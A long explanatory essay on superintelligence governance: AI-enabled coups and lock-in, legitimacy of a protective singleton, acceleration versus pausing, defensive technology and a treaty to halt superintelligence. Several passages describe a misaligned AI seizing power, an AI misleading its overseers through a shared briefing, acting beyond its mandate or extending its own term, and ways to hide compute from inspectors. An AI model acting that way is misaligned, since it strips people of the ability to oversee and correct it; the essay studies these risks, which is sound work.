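A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the danger of a coup and the danger of a rogue AI can grow together. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the job and could not easily ask other humans to check it, which would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. Better alignment might still seem to reduce the danger of a rogue AI while increasing the danger of a coup, since plotters need AI that does what they ask.

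### Tyranny without an end

Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of their citizens' lives, have so far been fairly short-lived. The economist Bryan Caplan examined why in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

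In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that succession and foreign rivals together weaken such regimes. A regime can outlive its founder only if the next leaders share his beliefs. To keep up with freer countries, it has to let those future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they see there may destroy their faith in the system. If it isolates them, it falls dangerously far behind. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem the main technological danger.

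The forum post *Singleton* is somewhat more hopeful. It tentatively concludes from history that dictatorships are not very stable, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But it also suggests that regimes are most likely to deteriorate just after a dramatic or violent change, and a singleton that won a race would begin with such a change. Few past societies show what happens without outside rivals. Tokugawa Japan, which the post mentions as an example of isolation, lasted more than 200 years and fell in 1868, after American warships had forced it to open its ports.

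In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could prevent everything that usually ends a regime. Lock-in means that values or a regime become practically impossible to change for a very long time. A ruler could store his goals in an AI, or in a digital copy of his own mind, that would never grow old. This system could compare other AIs with the stored original and reset any that had changed. AI soldiers and workers would replace people who might rebel or stop working, and backups in many places would survive local disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, provided it began with enough power to defend itself.

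Digital storage makes preserving goals the easiest part. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular digit between checks, the chance that two or more have that digit wrong is about three in a trillion. A majority vote among the copies will therefore correct nearly every error, which is more accurate than any human institution has been in copying its founders' intentions.

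Keeping power is harder than winning it. If succession, foreign pressure and internal revolt each have a 2% chance of ending a tyranny in any year, it will last about 17 years on average. Without foreign rivals or a succession problem, the average rises to 50 years. To average 10,000 years, the tyranny would also have to reduce the yearly chance of a successful revolt to 0.01%. AI would therefore have to remove nearly every source of change. The ruler would also need an AI that reliably held his goals, because otherwise the AI's own goals would become permanent instead.

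Caplan, in a chapter that Econlib (2008) quotes, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. He particularly worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would become the excuse for world government. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks a truly perpetual tyranny is much less likely than 5%, and its rough calculation puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Part of the disagreement is about how long a regime has to last to count.

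These estimates also cover futures in which nobody ever rules the world. If the chance of a singleton forming were 25%, and a lasting world tyranny could arise only under a singleton, Caplan's 5% would mean a 20% chance of tyranny once a singleton existed. Someone who proposes to create a singleton should use the higher figure or explain why theirs would be safer than average.

Making values permanent could do great harm even if the founders were decent people. If a well-meaning group in 1750 could have fixed its values forever, it might have preserved slavery. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists other developments that could have extremely lasting effects, including immortal people and the ability to design new kinds of beings. He thinks it fairly likely that people will develop ways to produce such lasting effects within our lifetimes,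 but he is not very confident.

### Freedom under a kind ruler

Even if a singleton avoided all of this and treated people well, the philosopher Philip Pettit would deny that they were free. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has an unchecked power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. By this definition, a slave with a gentle master is not free, because the master could change his mind. Sparrow's objection to the God Machine relies on the same idea.

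Under existing institutions, people can reduce domination by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Rost argues that this remedy fails with a superintelligence, because the domination comes from the difference in ability between the AI and people. A constitution may give people the right to overrule the AI, but that right means little if they can't exercise it in practice.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from the ability to rule well. John Rawls thought political power was legitimate only if those who used it could justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail this test. Its reasoning may be opaque, in which case better tools might reveal it, or incomprehensible, in which case no human could follow it even with full access. He expects the second, more serious failure, because an AI limited to reasoning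 that humans could follow would lose much of its advantage.

People may be able to oversee a superintelligence without fully understanding it, because it's often easier to check an answer than to find it. A chemist can test a new drug without knowing how a computer discovered it. Similarly, a government could ask a superintelligence for proposals and reject any that people can't verify. But this would work badly for a world police force, which might have to act within minutes on evidence that nobody else understood.

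Joseph Raz, another philosopher, suggested an easier standard, under which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People would then only need to judge its record, but a protective singleton's record would be unusually hard to judge. A century without an engineered plague would look much the same whether the singleton had stopped ten attacks or nobody had attempted one. The AI could also influence the figures people used to assess it.

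Rost observes that safeguards which normally fail separately could fail together. Suppose nine overseers vote on whether an AI has abused its power, five votes are enough to stop it, and each overseer has an independent 10% chance of missing an abuse. They would fail to stop an abuse only about once in 1,100 cases. If all nine instead rely on the same briefing from the AI, and are all misled by it 10% of the time, they would fail once in ten. Adding overseers would not help unless they had their own sources of information.

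Rost takes his standards from democratic theory, which might seem to guarantee that any superintelligence would fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards. Central banks, for example, are largely accountable because legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. That is a fair reply, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about results. Most people already live under powers they cannot contest, since they have no vote in any of the nine states with nuclear weapons. Those states can at least restrain one another, but nobody could restrain a singleton. Someone who thought extinction was otherwise likely could reasonably accept some loss of freedom to prevent it, though others might reasonably refuse to let that person decide for them.

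### Designs for a limited singleton

Defenders of a protective singleton have suggested several ways to make one safer. The most modest is an enforcer that only blocks catastrophes. Rost examines a similar design, in which a superintelligence has one task, such as monitoring existential risks, and national governments keep all their other powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job.

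Even then, Rost expects the AI's role to grow. Legislatures that see it perform well may give it more tasks. In an emergency it may act beyond its mandate, and if it succeeds, people will probably approve afterwards. The limits of that mandate would also be vague, because pandemics, trade and war affect each other. Rost thinks firm constitutional limits and independent review could control this growth. They might slow it considerably, but the reviewers would need the power to enforce a ruling against the AI.

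An enforcer with a narrow purpose may also need to interfere with a great many people. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, an enforcer that detected 99% of them but wrongly suspected one innocent person in a thousand would have about 8 million innocent suspects and fewer than 8,000 guilty ones. A superintelligence might wrongly suspect only one innocent person in a million, which would reduce the innocent suspects to about 8,000, but its overseers would have trouble confirming that accuracy.

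Bostrom suggests keeping many different societies inside the singleton. This would restore one of the endings Caplan describes, because people in a harsh society could see how others lived, though they would benefit much more if they could also leave. But freer neighbours threaten a regime by their example partly because they can defend themselves, and societies inside a singleton would be free only as long as the singleton allowed it. A reader of Caplan's extracts argued that a democratic world federation would be hard to corrupt because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. In a protective singleton, a would-be dictator could always use the threat of hidden terrorists instead.

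Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check each other, which would also avoid dependence on a single system. The systems would have to differ enough not to share the same flaw, which may be difficult because developers often train their models on similar data with similar methods. If each system could block the others, they might fail to agree in an emergency, and the world would be close to multipolar again.

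Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should take its goals from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. This answers part of the worry about lock-in, because a group using this method in 1750 would not simply have imposed its own opinions. Its members might have rejected slavery if they had known and thought more.

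The proposal still leaves its designers with important choices, such as whether to include children or animals and how much agreement to require. People's wishes might differ widely even after unlimited reflection, in which case the AI would either do very little or have to favour some people over others. Its conclusions would also be hard to check. If it concluded that people would, on reflection, want something they now find horrifying, it might be right or it might be faulty. A veto for living people would protect them from such a fault but also let them block moral progress. A more practical version would ask the public directly. Rost cites research in which rules written through public deliberation guided an AI as well as rules written by experts. That makes broad consultation feasible for today's models, though a project in a race would be tempted to postpone it.

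The last safeguard is a time limit on power. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy within 16 days in 458 BC and resigned at once. Rost attributes the office's success to the dictators' limited power, since they lived among people who could punish them. But Sulla became dictator without a fixed term in 82 BC, though he later stepped down, and Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC.

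An AI might keep to a time limit on its power better than a Roman general, because the methods that could preserve a tyrant's goals could also preserve an instruction to shut down. Its makers would have to decide whether anyone could extend the term. If someone could, each renewal would give the singleton or its commanders another chance to stay in power, probably by warning that the danger would return without them. If nobody could, the protection might end in the middle of a crisis. Goertzel's AI Nanny would avoid that gap by handing control to a more intelligent successor, but people would then be even less able to contest its power.

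## Speeding up technology on purpose as a safety measure

Some economists and philosophers argue that speeding up technology can make the world safer, though most people who would race to build a protective singleton see haste as a drawback. If speed does help, premise 6 becomes easier to defend, because hurrying would remove some risk even if nobody ended up in control of the world.

Advocates of acceleration differ on what to speed up. Some want all technology to advance faster, so that humanity gets through a dangerous period sooner and can spend more on safety. Others want advanced AI as early as possible because they expect it to help with other dangers. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Only the case for faster AI directly supports a race to superintelligence, since someone can want faster vaccines or economic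 growth without wanting that race.

### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time the world spends in a dangerous condition. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and hurrying does not necessarily make the move safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls this a transition risk.

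Delay adds to state risk, but it can reduce transition risk if people use the time well. Suppose that wars, engineered diseases and other background dangers carry a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe, and that a successful transition to superintelligence would end them. A 20-year delay then carries about a 4% risk of catastrophe from these dangers, since 0.998²⁰ is about 0.96. Suppose also that launching now carries a 15% risk. If 20 years of safety research would cut that to 8%, delay lowers the total risk to about 12%. If the research would cut it only to 13%, delay raises the total to about 16%. Delay lowers the total risk only if research brings the transition risk below about 11.5%.

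One can also decide each year whether to wait another. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than the background risk multiplied by the chance of success. At the start of the example, this threshold is 0.2% × 0.85, or 0.17 percentage points. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, traces this kind of rule to a 2021 model by Damon Binder.

The example assumes that superintelligence would end all the background risk, which favours speed. If it only halved that risk, a 20-year delay would add about 2% to the risk, and cutting the transition risk to 13% would be just enough to justify waiting.

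People also disagree about how much risk to accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because they could persuade such people to launch AGI sooner.

### Whether growth buys safety

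Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has since argued for an American lead in AI, suggested in a 2020 paper on economic growth that the world may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his view, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's long-term chances of survival. He later developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell.

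*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world in which the level of technology alone determines the annual risk of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast through a dangerous stretch, the world spends half as long there and faces half the cumulative risk. If the danger never fades, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. Stopping doesn't help, because even a small annual risk makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Returning to the technology of 1924 would mean facing the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

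They then add a government that can give up some consumption to make the world safer. In this version, the annual risk is

δ = δ̄ · Aᵅ · xᵝ,

where A is the level of technology, δ̄ is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps. The exponent α measures how quickly new technology increases the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it.

At first people are fairly poor, so extra consumption matters more to them than a slightly lower risk. They keep x at 1, and the danger rises with technology. As they get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Eventually the risk falls. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed this pattern as countries developed.

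Long-term survival in the model requires β to be greater than α, so that society can reduce the risk by spending all its new wealth on safety without getting poorer. It also requires γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be greater than 1. This means that each doubling of consumption adds less to people's welfare than the one before.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5, and today's annual risk is about 0.1%. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, cutting the risk in every future year by about 2.6% would have the same effect.

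A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, uses their work to argue that faster AI may be safer. But the 2024 model speeds up all technology, including protective technology, so it does not show that speeding up AI alone would help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth helps partly by making regulation strict sooner.

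Several changes to the assumptions reverse the result. In one of their examples, protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. If the danger from technology grows like the square root of time, the world has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like time to the power of 1.5, protection never catches up and catastrophe is certain. This is a problem for anyone who combines general acceleration with premise 2. If institutions can't keep up with technology now, they will fall further behind when it speeds up, unless greater wealth also makes them improve faster.

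The result also changes if the danger comes from inventing things rather than having them. If doubling the speed of invention doubles the annual risk, the world takes the same dangerous steps in half the time and faces the same total risk. If the annual risk more than doubles, faster invention makes the world less safe. Good policy can offset some of this, because faster invention gives people a stronger reason to take care. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their formula overstates this benefit by assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to have for itself.

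Rivalry between states is a more basic difficulty. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous weapons no matter how rich they become. The Cold War superpowers were far richer than any earlier states, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the eventual fall in risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model might not happen if an obstacle such as a lack of coordination prevented it. Its own calculations assume instead that the risk of extinction rises with consumption. Aschenbrenner's paper also allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy greatly increased the danger and returns to research diminished quickly.

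Timing matters too. A reader in another discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI mostly think about the next 20 to 100. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety while leaving growth unchanged. That would have much the same benefit as getting rich sooner, without speeding up the dangerous inventions.

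### How long to wait for superintelligence

The Stanford economist Charles Jones examines AI more directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it before stopping for good. In his simplest version, society should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, since ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. He assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

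How long society should use the AI depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, society should use it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by about 55 and brings a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and about a 4% chance of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity can survive only if γ is greater than 1, but in Jones's model a γ that high makes people much less willing to gamble on AI.

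Jones's planner accepts far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because the gamble then offers people longer lives as well as more goods. Bostrom focuses on this possibility in a 2026 paper, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

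That calculation measures only expected years of life, and it does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if losing meant immediate death. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long delay is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and nearly useless if it improves very slowly.

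Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a real AGI system instead of weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore move quickly to AGI, then pause for several months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A project racing a close rival can easily follow his advice to hurry but may find it much harder to pause.

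The paper also considers the case where only the interests of people alive today count. In that case, each year of waiting carries a risk of death of about 2.5%, roughly the rate for people with 40 years left, compared with the 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe in the earlier example. About 39% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year delay, so cutting the transition risk from 15% to 8% would not justify the delay. A two-year delay would be barely worthwhile if it cut the risk from 15% to 10%.

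In a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this standpoint is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism abhorrent under present circumstances and criticises Bostrom's paper for mostly favouring it. People who want a singleton to protect humanity's future need further argument before they can use Bostrom's result, because they are concerned with the chance that civilisation ends, and ordinary deaths during a delay do not change that chance.

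### The case for faster AI

One reason to keep training more powerful AI models is to avoid a computing overhang. If developers stopped while others kept making chips, unused computing power would build up. When the halt ended, developers could make one large jump in capability, which would leave society less time to adapt than a series of small steps. If computing power doubled every six months, developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year halt. Sam Altman used this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), suggesting that reaching AGI sooner might make the later rise in capability slower and safer.

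A halt would also slow the growth of computing power, since companies pay for data centres with money they earn or raise by promising better models. Governments could limit the supply of chips as well. A race gives companies a reason to build more chips. A year after Altman's essay, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he wanted to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production.

Developers do not have to use all the extra computing power at once, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a company whose computing power quadruples in a year. If the company waits a year, it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety research. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a halt that ends on a fixed date with no limits afterward.

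Another argument is that careful developers should hurry to stay ahead of reckless ones. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader eventually uses it to be more careful. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That year is the most time the leader could spend on safety without falling behind. Going faster would lengthen that time only if the rival could neither copy the leader's methods nor speed up too.

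In Perry World House's collection of essays on the AGI race, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage finds signs that companies have used their time to move faster instead. They used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

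AI could also help to make AI safe. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But the same models also speed up capability research. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a company uses half of its computing power for capability research and only 5% for safety. If AI made both kinds of research five times faster, the balance between them would not change, and people would have less time to check the results. AI's help is most useful if companies move people and computers from capability to safety once capable models exist, which supports Bostrom's pause more than it supports a race.

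The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same Perry World House collection as Brundage, argues that faster progress could make relations between states more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do or how they will react. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and fairly open transition would shorten the dangerous period. AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and make fewer mistakes in a crisis.

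Kreps treats uncertainty as a state risk, which builds up with time. Halving the uncertain period would reduce the danger only if the annual chance of war less than doubled, and a race might well double it. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make the balance of power harder to judge. AGI would not necessarily end the uncertainty, because governments would then have to guess who was closest to superintelligence.

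Her argument also assumes that governments can see their rivals' test results and roughly how much computing power they use. She admits that a country that shares such information could lose out to one that does not. A state that hoped to win sole control of the world would have a strong reason to keep its progress secret. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so her fast transition may be slower than the one that worries Brundage, who predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people.

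Cold War history supports Kreps's concern about uncertainty more than her call for speed. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Faster missile development had helped create this fear, which eased after photographs from the first spy satellites showed by 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand shocks however fast AI develops, which would help whether or not Kreps is right.

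### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei argued the opposite in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, he argued that slower gains in capability could provide an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research on what happens inside AI models. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

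Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Others were less receptive. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump responded that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Rendall and colleagues.

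The evaluators could reveal a danger that a company had missed or hidden, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Slowing down depends on coordination, which is harder because the companies would have to give up sales or risk falling behind. Smaller rivals might also suspect that a leading company wants a slower pace to protect its position. That suspicion would be a fair reason to apply the limits to the leader first, but it has no bearing on whether Amodei is right about the danger.

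Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, so he shares some of the pessimism behind premise 2. But the pacing he calls for would give institutions time to catch up, whereas a protective singleton would take over their work. His plan fails if institutions are too slow to agree on that pacing.

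Gan models what extra time might achieve between the arrival of an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of permanent loss of control. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1%. It also promises to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake.

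Without better protection, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into that research, each halving would take 2.9 months under Gan's assumptions, and the work would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, but it also needs time to develop the AI. Gan calculates that nobody can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

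Under his preferred plan, the company would do only safety research at first, then repeat its normal development path with part of its larger computing supply. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for both promises to hold under this plan, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, and the model does not include how rivals would react. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so nobody knows whether a year or two would be enough.

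In Gan's account, a pause stops the step risk of training a stronger model, but the state risk from models already in use continues. A long pause with powerful models in wide use could therefore be worse than a shorter one with tight limits on their use.

### Speeding up only the defences

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. The order in which inventions arrive can matter more than their average speed. For example, a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI might soon transform the world. Some scientists would need to work on goals other than faster progress, but science would not have to slow down.

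Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a similar idea called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for faster progress on defences against physical attacks, diseases, cyberattacks and misinformation. He wants people to be able to use these defences without handing power to a central authority. Mass surveillance might stop some terrorists, but it would not meet this standard. A singleton's AI would not meet it either, because it could use the power needed to stop every attack to rule.

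Defences can be hard to tell apart from weapons. Nielsen quotes von Neumann's warning that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen also mentions scientists who were trying to make mice infertile to control pests and accidentally made the mousepox virus far more lethal. An attacker could likewise learn from a new vaccine method how to get around immunity.

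Air filters, good masks and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs are easier to classify. They do little to help anyone make a disease, and they work against germs that nobody has identified yet. Vaccines target specific germs and take longer to become available. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. AI that designs molecules faster would do little to shorten those trials, while an attacker would not need to run any. Defences installed before an outbreak avoid much of this disadvantage.

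Recent evidence on biology is mixed. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so the study does not show that any of the designs would work as a weapon.

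Attackers also need practical skill. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete all the tasks than those who had only the internet, though they did somewhat better on some tasks. This result is reassuring about those models, but much stronger ones have appeared since.

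In computer security, the same skills help both attackers and defenders. At the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used kinds of software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded.

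Finding flaws faster doesn't guarantee a safer system. If defenders fix 99% of a program's 1,000 flaws, ten remain. An attacker with an independent 20% chance of finding each one has about an 89% chance of finding at least one. But attackers and defenders who use the same AI will often find the same flaws, so whoever looks first has an advantage. Developers can therefore help by giving defenders access to a new model before releasing it to the public.

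Software fixes help only if people install them. The WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017 because many computers lacked a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Funding maintenance at hospitals and power companies may therefore improve security more than another advance in AI would.

Buterin does not expect defences to be enough against superintelligence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if stricter liability laws proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. This would give a small group of institutions a great deal of power, though only over one kind of equipment, and no single institution could keep the chips running.

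## Ways to gain protection without a race

Buterin's emergency limit on computing power is one of several plans for reducing the danger without a race. Other plans would ban superintelligence for now, build it jointly, spread its ownership through the stock market, or give international bodies power over one dangerous technology each. Each plan's value depends on whether anyone could enforce it, whether it could be ready in time, who would hold power, and whether people could undo a mistake.

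### A halt to superintelligence

A moratorium is an agreed halt to developing a technology until stated conditions are met. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates. AI companies had ignored the institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

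Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to fill that gap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that an American halt alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want every country to take part.

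Their main limit is on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These are strict limits. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and the FRONTIER Act now before Congress covers only developers who exceed 100 times that limit.

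The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, wants to stop the development of AGI as well as superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable but avoids that combination. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power used to train and run models, partly through security features in the chips. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had been careful.

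MIRI's draft mainly controls training, so it could not easily contain a dangerous model that someone had already trained. Aguirre's cap on running models would address this weakness. Liability is a less convincing deterrent, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Users might also connect several tools into a system that acts on its own.

### How inspectors would check a halt

Governments would start with a register of chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so officials could record new ones as they left the factory. To find existing chips, they would require owners to declare them, then compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, and reports from spies and whistleblowers. Under MIRI's draft, owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored data centres. That many H100s were worth about $500,000 in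 2025.

Inspectors at those data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first, because chips that can reliably report their own use are still at an early stage. Inspectors would also check that developers with permission to train medium-sized models used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

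If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone could try to cheat by linking 100 such groups, which would take only about a week if the connections between them wasted little time. A government could also hide a large data centre, so inspectors would need several ways of finding one. If they had five independent methods, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 92%, but a government that controlled its power company and press might defeat several at once.

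A country could also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to dismantle their chips and chip factories, which might delay such a country by a decade or more, but decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI. Other members would have to respond quickly, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if those failed, by disrupting the country's AI project.

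Better algorithms would weaken the limits every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. To keep the same level of protection, governments would have to cut the number of chips allowed without monitoring from 16 to five after one year, and to one after two and a half. Before long they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold.

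Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They think that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for officials to interview. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because people can develop new ideas without buildings or power lines that inspectors could find. Even the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a scientist defected. A ban could still slow research considerably, since many researchers would obey it and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power.

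### When a halt could start, and how it could end

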